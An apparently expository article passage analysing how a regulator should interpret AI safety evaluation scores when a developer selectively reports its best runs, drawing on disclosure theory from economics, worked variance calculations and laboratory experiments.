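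The results also apply to a regulator that asks for several scores instead of one. If the developer must report its K highest runs, the scores are no longer independent, since each is an upper limit on the next. Di Tillio and colleagues' second theorem covers this case under a stricter condition. For noise added to θ, f/F must be logconcave, where f is the density of the noise. Normal and logistic noise still meet this condition, and exponential noise still does not. The theorem also covers noise whose spread depends on the model's true safety, as it would on a test where scores bunch up near 100.

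They also let the two sides grade runs differently. The developer picks a run by its own in-house score and sends the transcript, which the regulator grades again. If the extra noise from regrading has a logconcave density, selection helps or harms under the same conditions as before, but the effect is weaker. For example, with normal noise, if half of the variance in the regulator's score comes from its own grading, choosing the best of ten runs cuts the total variance from 1 to 0.67, compared with 0.34 when regrading adds no noise.

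How much information is left depends heavily on whether the developer picks from a fixed number of runs. Suppose it instead reruns the test until a score reaches 90 and reports only that score. The regulator then sees a draw from the part of the bell curve above 90, and Di Tillio and colleagues prove that with normal noise, a higher bar always leaves the regulator worse off. A weak model fails more often before it reaches 90, but the report doesn't show those failures. When the developer has exactly ten runs, a weak model's failures do affect the report, because they leave it with a lower best score.

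### Very many runs

The table suggests that normal noise differs from logistic noise in the long run, even though selection helps with both. The hazard rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), distinguishes the two cases. It is the density of the noise at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. When it is high, noise that has reached x is unlikely to go much further. For normal noise, the hazard rate is about 1.5 at one standard deviation above the mean and 3.3 at three, and it keeps rising. For exponential noise, it is 1 everywhere above the minimum.

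By Di Tillio and colleagues' third theorem, a regulator receiving the best of ever more runs ends up learning θ if and only if the hazard rate rises without limit. Otherwise the hazard rate levels off, and the regulator ends up as well informed as if it had received a single run with Gumbel noise. The variance of that noise is π²/6 divided by the square of the final hazard rate, which gives the 1.64 in the exponential row. Logistic noise with unit variance has a final hazard rate of about 1.81, which gives a variance of 0.50, so the best of a million logistic runs is as informative as two random ones.

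With normal noise the regulator does learn θ in the end, but extremely slowly. The remaining variance is close to

π²/(12 ln n).

Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) misprint this variance as growing with ln n, but the constants they give lead to the formula above, and their argument relies on the variance tending to zero. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, halving the variance means squaring the number of runs, from 10 to 100 and then from 100 to 10,000. A developer would need several thousand runs before its best score was as informative as ten randomly chosen scores.

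The limit theorem can also mislead when applied to any number of runs a developer could carry out. Di Tillio and colleagues consider distributions with density proportional to exp(−|x|^γ), which include the bell curve at γ = 2 and Laplace noise at γ = 1. Any γ above 1, however close, gives full information in the limit. They conclude that the harm from an exponential tail doesn't survive extreme selection, since an arbitrarily similar distribution reverses it. That is true in the limit, but at γ = 1.1, the usual approximation for extreme values makes the best of a million runs less informative than two random ones.

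All of these theorems assume that the noise has a logconcave density, which rules out tails thicker than exponential. If the noise followed a power law, very large errors would be more common, and the spread of the best score would keep growing with n. A higher score would also not always be better news, since an extreme enough score would mainly be evidence of a large error.

### When the developer wants a low score

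On a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice with a cyberattack, a low score is reassuring, so a biased developer sends its lowest run and the regulator adds points instead of subtracting them. Everything above still holds, with 1 − F in place of F and the lower tail in place of the upper. The table's rows for the bell curve and the logistic distribution stay the same because both distributions are symmetric.

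Skewed noise gives a very different result. With exponential noise, the lowest of n runs has a variance of 1/n², which is 0.01 for ten runs. That equals the variance of the average of a hundred random runs and is a tenth of the variance of the average of all ten. The lowest run is this precise because exponential noise has a minimum value, and the lowest run lies closest to it. A regulator that saw all ten scores would base its estimate on the lowest one, so it loses no information when the developer reports only that score.

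Noise on capability tests may well be skewed in the opposite direction. If an AI agent usually performs near its ability but occasionally fails badly, because a tool crashed or it misread the instructions, the long tail is on the low side. The lowest of the developer's ten runs then comes from the long tail, and the remaining variance is 1.55 if that tail is exponential. A regulator therefore needs to know which side of the distribution has the long tail and whether the developer is selecting from that side.

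Showing the regulator the higher of two runs and showing it the lower cannot both be worse for the regulator than showing it a random run. Di Tillio and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment in which a developer draws two runs, tosses a coin, and shows the regulator the higher run on heads and the lower on tails. If the regulator doesn't see the coin, this is the same as seeing a random run, and seeing the coin cannot make the regulator worse off. But a regulator that sees the coin knows it is getting the higher run half the time and the lower run the other half, so the two cannot both be worse than a random run. With exponential noise, for example, the higher of two runs has a variance of 1.25 and the lower has a variance of 0.25, for an average of 0.75. The thought experiment also implies that when noise is symmetric, neither direction of selection can be harmful for every decision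 the regulator might face.

### Pass or fail

So far a score could take any value, but many evaluations end in a pass or a fail, and selection can then remove nearly all the information. Suppose a safe model passes a test on 95% of runs, an unsafe model passes on 50%, and the regulator starts out thinking the two equally likely. One random pass raises its belief that the model is safe from 50% to 66%. If the developer instead had five runs and chose a pass to send, the belief rises only to 51%, because even an unsafe model passes at least once in five runs 97% of the time.

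In the next table, a safe model counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, so the regulator's belief has a variance of 0.25 before any report arrives.

| Runs to choose from | Belief that the model is safe after a pass | How often the developer has only fails to send | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 27.5% | 0.187 |
| 2 | 57% | 12.6% | 0.215 |
| 5 | 51% | 1.6% | 0.246 |
| 10 | 50.02% | 0.05% | 0.2499 |

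If the regulator saw all five results, the remaining variance would be 0.070. Five straight passes would raise its belief to 96%.

Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects of adding runs. An unsafe model becomes more likely to produce a good result, which makes good results less informative (the imitation effect). But a bad result becomes stronger evidence that the model is unsafe, because only a developer with nothing better would send it (the revelation effect). In the table, a fail from a developer with five runs is practically proof that the model is unsafe, with odds of 100,000 to 1, but it is so rare that it hardly helps the regulator.

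On a hard test, though, the best of several runs can give the regulator more information than a single random run. If a safe model passes only 20% of runs and an unsafe one 5%, a single random run leaves a variance of 0.237. The best of five leaves 0.200 and the best of ten leaves 0.184, because a safe model usually passes at least once in that many runs and an unsafe one usually doesn't. With fifty runs, the unsafe model nearly always passes at least once too, and the variance rises to 0.240.

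Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, found that when a sender can prove only part of what he knows, rules limiting his choice of what to disclose can make his disclosures more informative. According to Farina and colleagues, Fishman and Hagerty also showed that, for one reported result with two possible values, informativeness need not fall steadily as n grows, and found conditions under which it eventually reaches zero. In a related model with binary outcomes, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found that an evaluator loses from selective reporting when accepting a treatment is costly enough.

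Farina and colleagues extended the result to any finite set of possible results and any fixed number of reported results. They assume that every model can get every result. If each model has at least probability p > 0 of getting the top result on a single run, the probability that it never does so in n runs is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With enough runs, every developer will almost certainly report the top result, and the regulator will learn almost nothing from it. The assumption that every model can get every result is essential, because if an unsafe model could never pass, one pass would prove safety no matter how many attempts the developer had made.

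Their example has four possible results, A to D. The best, A, comes up on 45% of draws when the truth is favourable and on 10% when it isn't. They measure informativeness by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's decision. When the sender reports one result, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.48 with a single draw, 0.45 with ten and 0.05 with fifty. The square of the correlation is the share of the receiver's initial variance that the report removes, so this share falls from 23% with one draw to 0.25% with fifty. When the sender reports three results, the predicted correlation rises from 0.70 with three draws to 0.85 with ten, then falls to 0.24 with fifty.

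### Why a fine scale behaves differently

With normal noise, more runs always help the regulator, but on a finite scale enough runs make the report worthless. A finite scale has a top score, so the best scores of weak models eventually catch up with those of strong models, which can rise no further. Normal noise has no upper limit, so two models six points apart have best scores that are six points apart on average, whether each had ten runs or ten thousand. The scatter around those averages also shrinks as the number of runs grows.

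Real scores always have a maximum, so the finite result eventually applies as the number of runs grows. Whether it matters in practice depends on how fine the scale is. A test of 75 questions, each of which the model answers safely 86% of the time, gives scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the running example. The probability of a perfect score on one run is about 1 in 80,000. A developer with ten runs is therefore very unlikely to get one, and the figures for normal noise are a reasonable guide. On a five-question test, the same model gets a perfect score nearly half the time, so ten runs will almost certainly include one.

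A regulator can also create this problem by rounding scores. If the models are again at 92 and 86 with normal noise, but the developer reports only whether its run scored at least 90, a pass on a randomly chosen run raises the probability that the model is the safer one from 50% to 81%. A pass chosen from ten runs raises it to only 55%, because the weaker model scores at least 90 at least once in ten runs 82% of the time. If the regulator had seen the best score, it could have set a higher passing score and kept both kinds of error to about 10%, as calculated above. Most of the information lost here is lost because selection and rounding are combined.

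### When to prefer a less informed source

A regulator may be able to choose between a single score from a developer, who has many runs and a stake in the outcome, and a single score from an outside tester, who has few runs but wants the same decision as the regulator. Haghtalab and colleagues compared the two and found that the better choice depends on the noise.

With normal noise, a sufficiently well-informed source is always preferable to a poorly informed one, however far its preferences are from the regulator's. But a biased source may need many more runs than an aligned one to be as useful. An aligned tester sends the run closest to its own estimate. If it has three runs and no other knowledge, that is always the middle score, which leaves a variance of 0.45. A strongly biased developer can match this with five runs. If the tester has ten runs, its chosen score leaves a variance of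 about 0.12, and the developer would need about a thousand runs to match it.

With Laplace noise, a biased developer may remain less informative than an aligned tester, however many runs the developer has. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the regulator should prefer any aligned tester with at least two runs to any developer with more, if the developer's preference gap is large enough. Their proof assumes that the tester knows θ and only has to choose a run that illustrates it. In that case, the closest of two runs leaves a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.82 for the best of a very large number. The tester can still do better without knowing θ. If it knows only its own three runs and sends the middle one, it leaves a variance of 0.32, while a developer sending its best run never gets below 0.70.

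In the 2024 summary of their work, Haghtalab and colleagues call this a "curse of informedness". A source with more evidence has more extreme evidence to choose from, so receivers may prefer a source who knows less. The curse arises only when the source and receiver have different preferences and the noise has a thick tail on the side the source favours. With normally distributed noise, a strongly biased developer's report only gets better as the developer does more runs.

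The curse can be severe on pass-or-fail tests. In the example above, an aligned tester with one run leaves a variance of 0.187, less than the 0.246 left by a biased developer with five runs. If the aligned tester also has five runs, it can send a pass when at least four of them passed and a fail otherwise. A pass then raises the regulator's belief to 84%, and the remaining variance is 0.090, not far above the 0.070 from seeing all five results.

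To compare sources this way, the regulator must know the shape of the tail, which is hard to learn because runs far out in the tail are rare. The value of a typical run depends much less on that shape. The middle of three runs leaves a variance of 0.45 with normal noise, 0.36 with exponential noise and 0.32 with Laplace noise, while the best of ten leaves 0.34, 1.55 and 0.77. A regulator that can't tell which kind of noise it faces loses little by relying on the aligned tester if the noise is normal, and avoids a much larger error if it is exponential or Laplace.

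## What changes when the number of runs is hidden

The corrections so far all use the number of runs, which the developer knows but the regulator may not. The regulator can't infer that number from the preference gap, so it must rely on the reported score alone.

### One score, two unknowns

Gumbel noise gives the cleanest example. As Di Tillio and colleagues showed, taking the best of n Gumbel runs only moves the noise upwards, by an amount proportional to log n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the reported score is

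x = θ + 3.12 ln n + noise,

where the noise has the same distribution for every n. True safety and the number of runs enter only as a sum. A developer with a hundred runs of one model and a developer with ten runs of a model 7.2 points safer have exactly the same chance of reporting any given score. Even a thousand such reports would not tell the regulator which developer it was dealing with.

Normal noise is slightly more helpful, because the best of a hundred runs varies less than the best of ten. If the developer repeated the whole exercise several dozen times on the same model, the regulator could estimate n from the spread of the reports. A single report has no spread, so with a diffuse prior it leaves the regulator's beliefs about n unchanged.

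Suppose the regulator thinks 10 and 100 runs are equally likely. The selection shift is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 runs and 2.51 for 100, so the best correction is the average, about 2.02 standard deviations, or 8.1 points. A reported 92 becomes 83.9. The remaining variance comes partly from the scatter of the best score around its own average, which adds 0.26 (the mean of the two variances when n is known). The regulator's correction is also too large or too small by about half a standard deviation, which adds 0.23. The total is 0.50, the same as the variance from averaging two random runs.

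The next table adds two other states of belief. In both, every listed number of runs is equally likely, and the developer always sends its best score.

| Possible numbers of runs | Points to subtract | Remaining variance | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 100 | 8.1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10, 100 or 1,000 | 9.7 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 1 or 10 | 3.1 | 1.26 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the regulator doesn't know whether the developer ran the test once or ten times. This leaves the regulator worse off than a single random run would, although it would be better off if it knew there had been ten. Its correction also treats developers unequally. A developer that ran the test once loses 3.1 points on average for selection it didn't do, and one that ran it ten times keeps 3.1 points it should have lost.

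A regulator does worse by guessing the number of runs than by treating it as uncertain. If it assumes ten runs when there were a hundred, its correction is 3.9 points too small and its average squared error is 1.12, again higher than it would be with a random run.

If the regulator already has some idea of how safe the model is, a higher score leads it to suspect a larger n. Under the earlier prior, centred on 80 with a standard deviation of 5, a report of 92 is more likely to come from a hundred runs than from ten. The regulator's belief in a hundred runs therefore rises from 50% to about 63%, and it decides on 82.9. If it had known there were ten runs, it would have decided on 84.8. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* describes a related 2025 result by Rappoport, in which the receiver acts less favourably towards a sender that it expects to hold more information.

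The same 2026 paper also describes a 2025 model by Gao in which the sender sometimes discloses bad results as well as good ones, so that its evidence resembles what it would have held if the truth were different. A developer that can send only one score can't do this.

### When the developer pays for its runs

So far, something outside the developer's control, such as a deadline, has fixed the number of runs, n. If the developer chooses n and pays for each run, the regulator can try to infer n. Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a sender that privately decides how many results to collect, sees them all, and reports the best.

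Suppose each extra point of trust is worth $100,000 to the developer, each run costs $20,000, and scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The tenth run raises the expected best score by 0.215 points, worth $21,500, and the eleventh raises it by 0.19 points, worth $19,000, so the developer stops at ten. A regulator that knows these figures can work out that there were ten runs and subtract 6.15 points from the reported score.

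The developer has spent $200,000 and on average receives exactly the decision its model deserves, but it can't save money by secretly running the test only once. That would save $180,000, but its score would be 6.15 points lower on average and the regulator would still subtract 6.15, which would cost the developer $615,000. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that with Gumbel noise the extra runs are pure waste, since they don't leave the regulator better informed either. With normal noise, they at least make the report more precise.

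What the developer stands to gain now matters, although it didn't when the number of runs was fixed. At $1,400 a run, or with about fourteen times as much at stake, the developer would do about a hundred runs. But the regulator can misjudge these figures somewhat and still correct fairly well. If a run costs $10,000 and the regulator believes it costs $20,000, the developer does 18 runs instead of ten, and the correction falls short by only 1.1 points. The larger difficulty is that a developer's costs and stakes may be as private as its test logs, in which case the regulator must again average over several possible values of n.

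Di Tillio and colleagues reach an optimistic conclusion for noise whose hazard rate rises without limit, such as normal noise. In their Proposition 3, the regulator pays for each result it examines. If runs are cheap enough for the developer, the regulator does better with one selected score than with any number of random runs it would choose to pay for, because the developer bears the cost of collecting so much evidence that its best score is very precise. Under their Proposition 4, such a regulator may even prefer one selected score to full disclosure of every run. But precision grows very slowly with the number of runs, so runs may have to be cheap enough for the developer to do thousands. The argument is also stronger when each result is a long transcript that somebody must check than when it is a test score, because ten scores take hardly longer to read than one.

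Emeric Henry found in 2009 that a sender may do more research when nobody can observe how much it does, according to the summary in Lou (2023), *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*. The extra research counteracts the receiver's inference that the sender is disclosing selectively.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

The oldest theory of hidden evidence covers the simplest case, in which the sender has one result or none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Unraveling predicts that they would disclose these forecasts. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the explanation that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding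 bad news or has no news.

For the regulator, let q be the probability that a developer has tested its model, and suppose that a test reveals θ exactly. Developers with results above some cutoff, γ, disclose them. The others stay silent, alongside those that have nothing to show. At the cutoff a developer must be indifferent, so γ is also the score that the regulator assigns to silence. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, give Jung and Kwon's condition for the cutoff in a form equivalent to

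(1 − q)(m − γ) = q H(γ).

Here m is the average of θ before any report, and H(γ) is the average amount by which θ falls short of γ, counted as zero when θ is at least γ. The left side is how much the regulator underrates developers without evidence, and the right side is how much it overrates those hiding some. These are equal, so its assessment of silent developers is right on average.

If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, then m is 50 and H(γ) is γ²/200. The cutoff is 41 when half of developers have tested their models, 24 when 90% have, and 9 when 99% have. So even a 1% chance that a developer has not tested its model lets developers with the worst results hide them, whereas in the box-of-apples argument silence meant the box was empty.

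The regulator can't improve on this by being harsher. Suppose q is 90% and the regulator assumed that developers hide everything below 50. It would then assign a score of 29.5 to models with no reported result, because the hidden results would include some fairly good ones. If it assumed that developers hide only results below 10, it would assign 28.7. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski note that the assigned score is lowest at the equilibrium cutoff, so 24 is the lowest score the regulator can justify. This hurts developers that never ran the test, since their models average 50 but the regulator treats them as 24.

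Outside evidence can prompt a developer to reveal a result it had withheld. The abstract of Jung and Kwon's article describes investors who independently learn of bad news, after which managers disclose information showing that the news isn't as bad as investors feared. Those managers must have been withholding that information. Similarly, if an outside tester reports a bad score and the developer responds with an older, better score of its own, the response shows that the developer had withheld that score.

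All of this requires the regulator to know q. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski observe that Dye doesn't explain how investors would learn q. A regulator that must know the distribution of n faces a harder version of the same problem.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that a developer's ability to prove it has nothing to hide depends on what the regulator knows about its capacity, meaning the largest number of extra tests the developer could have run.

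In their model, the sender designs a first test and runs it in public. It may then run further tests in private, up to its capacity, and disclose whichever results it likes. The sender cares only about the receiver's decision. The benchmark is the payoff the sender would get if it could commit to running a single test and showing the result, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion.

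If the regulator knows that the capacity is ten, the developer can reach that benchmark by running ten meaningless tests, such as coin flips, and disclosing all ten results along with the public one. The regulator counts them and knows that no capacity was left for a hidden test. This works only if the regulator accepts every result, so a developer limited to one score can't do it. It also fails if the regulator is unsure whether the capacity is ten or eleven.

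The following example shows the damage that uncertainty does. A regulator can refuse release, allow limited release, or allow full release, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The regulator allows limited release if it thinks the probability that the model is safe is at least one-third, and full release if it is at least two-thirds. Its initial estimate is below one-third. With commitment, the developer's best public test sometimes proves the model unsafe and otherwise raises the regulator's estimate to exactly one-third, which is enough for limited release.

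Now suppose the developer has a 50% chance of being able to run one more test in private. After a good public result, it can run a test that settles whether the model is safe, and disclose the answer only if it is. The developer loses nothing by running this test because it can hide a bad result. But the regulator anticipates this. Half of the safe models would have come with proof, so when a good public result comes without it, the regulator's belief that the model is safe falls from one-third to one-fifth. It would then refuse release, even to a developer that had no second test to run.

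Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible when the sender, here the developer, could gain from revealing the truth in some state that the belief still allows. They prove that if the developer's ideal test produces such a belief, and the regulator's uncertainty about capacity is spread over enough possible values, the developer falls short of its benchmark in every equilibrium. In their proof, a developer with one more test can copy a developer with one fewer, then use the spare test to look for better news. Each extra test would therefore have to add at least a fixed amount to the developer's payoff, which can't continue through many steps because the payoff has a ceiling. But if the regulator is almost sure of the capacity, the developer gets close to its benchmark in some equilibrium.

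The regulator doesn't necessarily lose when the developer does. When the capacity could be arbitrarily large, Dai and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the regulator, not knowing how much the developer could be hiding, assumes the worst about anything short of proof. The developer responds with a public test that reveals the whole truth. But several equilibria are possible, and in others the developer may do almost as well as with full commitment.

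### A correct belief with no value

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a conclusion that favours the sender. They drop the public test, so the receiver sees only the results the sender chooses to disclose and the designs of the tests that produced them. Their first example is about adopting a product, and it applies directly to approving an AI model.

The model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator gains 1 from approving a safe model, loses 3 from approving an unsafe one, and gets 0 from refusing. It therefore approves only if it is at least 75% sure that the model is safe. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe. After each run, there is a probability r that the developer can do no more, so the average number of runs it can do is 1/r. The regulator knows r but not the actual number.

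The developer chooses a test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes with probability r/(r + 2). It runs this test as often as it can and discloses a pass if it has one. Adding up over all possible numbers of runs, an unsafe model fails every time with probability 2/3, so it produces a pass to show with probability 1/3. After seeing a pass, the regulator's belief that the model is safe is

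(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4,

which is just enough for approval.

| Average number of runs | Chance that an unsafe model passes one run | Belief if the pass came from a random run | Correct belief after a selected pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 75% |

The more runs the regulator suspects, the stricter the developer's test must be to persuade it. The regulator discounts a pass correctly, and three-quarters of the models it approves are safe, but it also approves a third of the unsafe models. It gains nothing from the evidence, because approving a model that passes has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0, the same as refusing every model without looking at the evidence.

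The report does not improve the regulator's decision, because the developer has designed the test so that no result makes it strictly better to approve. The report still looks useful by the measure used in earlier sections, since it halves the variance of the regulator's belief from 0.25 to 0.125.

The regulator loses because the developer designs the test with the approval threshold in mind, and the hidden runs let the developer offset any strictness it has to add. Even in the first row, where the developer has a single run and nothing to select from, the evidence is worthless. With an average of ten runs, one random result from the stricter test would be worth 0.43 to the regulator, out of a possible 0.50. But if the developer knew that the regulator would see a random result, it would go back to the easier test in the first row.

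The result extends well beyond this example. The sender can do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver can respond to unexpected evidence in a way the sender dislikes enough. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a revised version of the paper, Arieli and Stewart (2026) calculate the largest chance of having no test at which the sender can still do this well, and in the approval example this maximum is zero. The regulator would have to refuse silent developers, because otherwise developers with failed tests would stay silent too. A safe model that its developer couldn't test would then be refused, whereas with full commitment every safe model is approved.

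### Why the two papers differ

The public first test accounts for part of the difference. Dai and colleagues' sender can use its ideal test openly, but the receiver may suspect that it followed up with another test in private. Arieli and Stewart's sender does all its testing in private, so it has to design a test whose results look right after it selects which ones to show.

The larger difference between the papers is in what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main result uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which places no limits on those beliefs. In the three-option example, the regulator could therefore refuse release to a developer that produced conclusive proof of safety, because the proof came from the wrong test. That threat would deter the developer from running the private follow-up, so the good public result would keep its value. Dai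 and colleagues use a stricter concept, under which the receiver must believe conclusive proof whichever test it comes from.

The stricter concept seems to describe a regulator better, since a regulator would struggle to justify ignoring conclusive evidence, but the choice of concept makes no difference to the approval example. If the regulator is ready to approve, the developer gains nothing by proving its model safe, and if the regulator is certain the model has failed, the developer has no proof of safety to offer. Both of these regulator beliefs are therefore credible in Dai and colleagues' sense. Arieli and Stewart's revision shows that their result survives a requirement that the regulator accept conclusive evidence, if the regulator can still respond harshly enough to the possibilities the evidence doesn't rule out. When the sender cares only about the decision, this condition is equivalent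 to the credibility condition. The two papers' results therefore agree for a choice between approval and refusal but differ for graded decisions, where a developer granted limited release could still gain from proving its model safe.

### Stopping early, and records with a missing end

In Arieli and Stewart's example, the number of runs is unrelated to the model's safety. The two become related if the developer looks at each result before deciding whether to continue. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) is one of a group of papers about senders that test in private, one result at a time, and then choose what to disclose.

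Suppose the developer repeats the evaluation until the model scores 90 or more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, a model with a true score of 92 takes 1.4 runs on average, and a model with a true score of 86 takes 6.3. The number of runs is therefore itself evidence about safety, and a regulator that can't see it loses both that evidence and the means of correcting the score.

Lou studies a partial remedy, in which the sender can't skip results. To disclose its fifth result, it must also disclose the first four, but it can hide any later ones. His example is a professor who wants a pay rise from a dean. The dean initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She gives a small rise, worth 1 to him, once her estimate reaches 40%, and a big one, worth 1.2, at 80%. If she could see which tests he ran, he would choose one that good research always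 passes and bad research passes 3/8 of the time. A pass would raise her estimate to exactly 40%, and he would get the small rise half the time.

In private, he would follow a pass with a second, decisive test and add its result to the record only if it was good. The dean knows this, so she no longer takes a lone pass at face value. The professor's best response is a first test that bad research passes only 1/16 of the time. A pass then lifts her belief to 80% and earns him the big rise, after which he has no reason to look further. This happens 25% of the time. (Lou gives 40%, but the pass rates in the example imply 25%.)

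The professor's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the dean gets much better evidence. As in Dai and colleagues' fully revealing equilibrium, the receiver's suspicion helps it because the sender can overcome that suspicion only with a stronger test. Lou's professor can design any test he likes, but a developer that has only a noisy benchmark may have no stronger test to offer. Its regulator would then remain suspicious without getting better evidence.

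### When the runs are different tests

The ten runs in the example all repeated the same test. Developers can also vary the test by changing the prompts, the grader or the tools the model may use. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer that wants a low score could choose prompts that draw out less of the model's ability. Di Tillio and colleagues mention the equivalent problem in exams, where it is hard to write questions of equal difficulty, and say their model assumes that this problem does not arise.

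If the regulator can't see which version produced the score, differences between versions add to the noise in the scores the developer chooses from. Suppose each of ten runs uses a different version, and the versions vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 4 points of ordinary noise, the total standard deviation is 5. The best score is then 7.7 points above true safety on average instead of 6.15, and the regulator's typical error after the right correction rises from 2.3 points to 2.9.

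Knowing which version produced the reported score doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the developer does ten runs and reports a 92 from a version that the regulator knows is 10 points too easy. If all ten runs used that version, the 92 is also the luckiest of ten scores, so the regulator should subtract 10 points for the easy test and 6.2 for luck, which leaves 75.8. If the other nine runs used a version of normal difficulty, the reported run probably scored highest because its test was easier. Luck then accounts for only about one point, and the right figure is close to 81. The regulator sees the same score from the same version in both cases, but the right figures differ by about five points because of the versions used in the runs it didn't see.

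Arieli and Stewart construct a case in which the unseen tests reverse the meaning of the reported one. Their sender has three tests and wants the receiver to lean towards the truth, but only moderately. It secretly uses one test to learn the truth and runs the other two with a noisy design. When the truth is favourable, it discloses a favourable-sounding result if it has one. In equilibrium, the noisy design gives that result 42% of the time when the truth is favourable and 58% of the time when it is not, so the result on its own is evidence that the truth is unfavourable. The receiver correctly treats its disclosure as evidence that the truth is favourable, because a sender that knew otherwise would have disclosed the opposite result whenever it had one.

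## Whether people and statistical methods make the correction

The calculations so far assume that the regulator reasons perfectly from what it knows. Economists have tested whether people come close to this in laboratory games, where the experimenter can tell everyone how many results the sender chose from.

### Receivers who know how many results there were

Farina and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the ten-run example, with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and draws letters from it, which are the results A to D described earlier. A is much more common in the red urn. The sender sees the urn's colour and every letter drawn, and shows some of the letters to the receiver. The receiver then says how likely the urn is to be red, from 0 to 100. The sender earns more when this guess is higher,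 and the receiver earns more when it is more accurate.

The experiment had six versions, combining two limits on how many letters the sender could show (one or three) with three sizes of pool to choose from (no more letters than the limit, ten letters, or fifty). Everyone knew the limit and the pool size. Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners and learned after every round which urn had been used and which letters the sender had held. The results below come from the last 15 rounds.

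The receivers corrected in the right direction. When the sender had drawn only one letter and it was an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which matches Bayes' rule for a random A. When the sender had drawn fifty letters and showed an A, their average guess fell to 64%. If every sender had shown its best letter, the correct guess would have been about 50%, because even a yellow urn produces at least one A in fifty draws 99.5% of the time. But some senders held back their As when the urn was yellow, so the correct guess was somewhat higher.

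To measure the correction across all messages, Farina and colleagues converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and compared messages with the same average. The table shows how far guesses fell when the sender had a larger pool to choose from, and how far they should have fallen given what the senders actually did.

| Letters shown | Pool | Actual fall in the guess | Best fall | Share of the correction made |
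|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| up to 3 | 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| up to 3 | 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

Part of the shortfall may have little to do with selection, because people who underreact to evidence in general will also underreact to the size of the pool. The receivers also reacted too weakly to the letters themselves. When they saw one letter, an extra grade point raised their guess by 15.3 points, which is 79% of the correct 19.5 points.

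But selection made receivers' errors worse. When they saw one letter from a pool of one, their guesses were 5 points too high on average. When the one letter came from a pool of ten or fifty, their guesses were 10 to 12 points too high. When they saw three letters from a pool of three, their guesses had no significant error, but with three from a pool of fifty they were 11 points too high.

Farina and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple extension of their model, in which some receivers reason correctly and the rest naively treat a chosen letter as a random one and draw no conclusion from silence. The proportion of naive receivers stays the same in every version, but the average error grows with the pool because they overlook more selection.

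In the ten-run example, these figures suggest a large but tolerable error. A regulator that made two-thirds of the right correction would subtract 4.1 points from the best of ten runs instead of 6.15, so its estimates would be about two points too high on average. Its average squared error would be 9.7, compared with 5.5 after the full correction, 16 for a random run taken at face value, and about 43 for the best run with no correction. The regulator would have to miss more than half of the correction before its average squared error exceeded that of the random run.

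### Senders who decline to mislead

Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the last 15 rounds, 24% of them always showed the best letters they had, and 56% did so at least four times in five.

A minority of senders showed their best letters when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call them deception averse. The letters are real, so these senders can't lie, but they also seem unwilling to create a false impression with true evidence. When senders could show three letters out of fifty, 17% belonged to this group. They earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the theory. At the experiment's exchange rate, they gave up about 17 cents a round.

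These senders made the evidence more informative than it should have been. The next table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and three different guesses: the guess the theory predicts, the best guess a receiver could have made from the messages senders really sent, and the guess receivers did make. (The predictions differ slightly from those given earlier because they use the letters that the computer happened to draw.)

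| Letters shown | Pool | Theory | Best possible guess | Actual guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| up to 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| up to 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| up to 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With one letter from a pool of fifty, receivers were far better informed than the theory predicts, despite their mistakes, because enough senders were honest. With three letters from fifty, the receivers' errors outweighed the benefit of this honesty. The table reports correlations, which don't change if every guess is ten points too high, so it leaves out the further harm from the receivers' optimism.

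A regulator should be cautious about relying on deception aversion. The students gave up a few cents to avoid misleading a stranger, whereas a developer may have a product launch at stake. The students also knew the urn's colour for certain. A developer that has only noisy runs can more easily persuade itself that its best run is representative.

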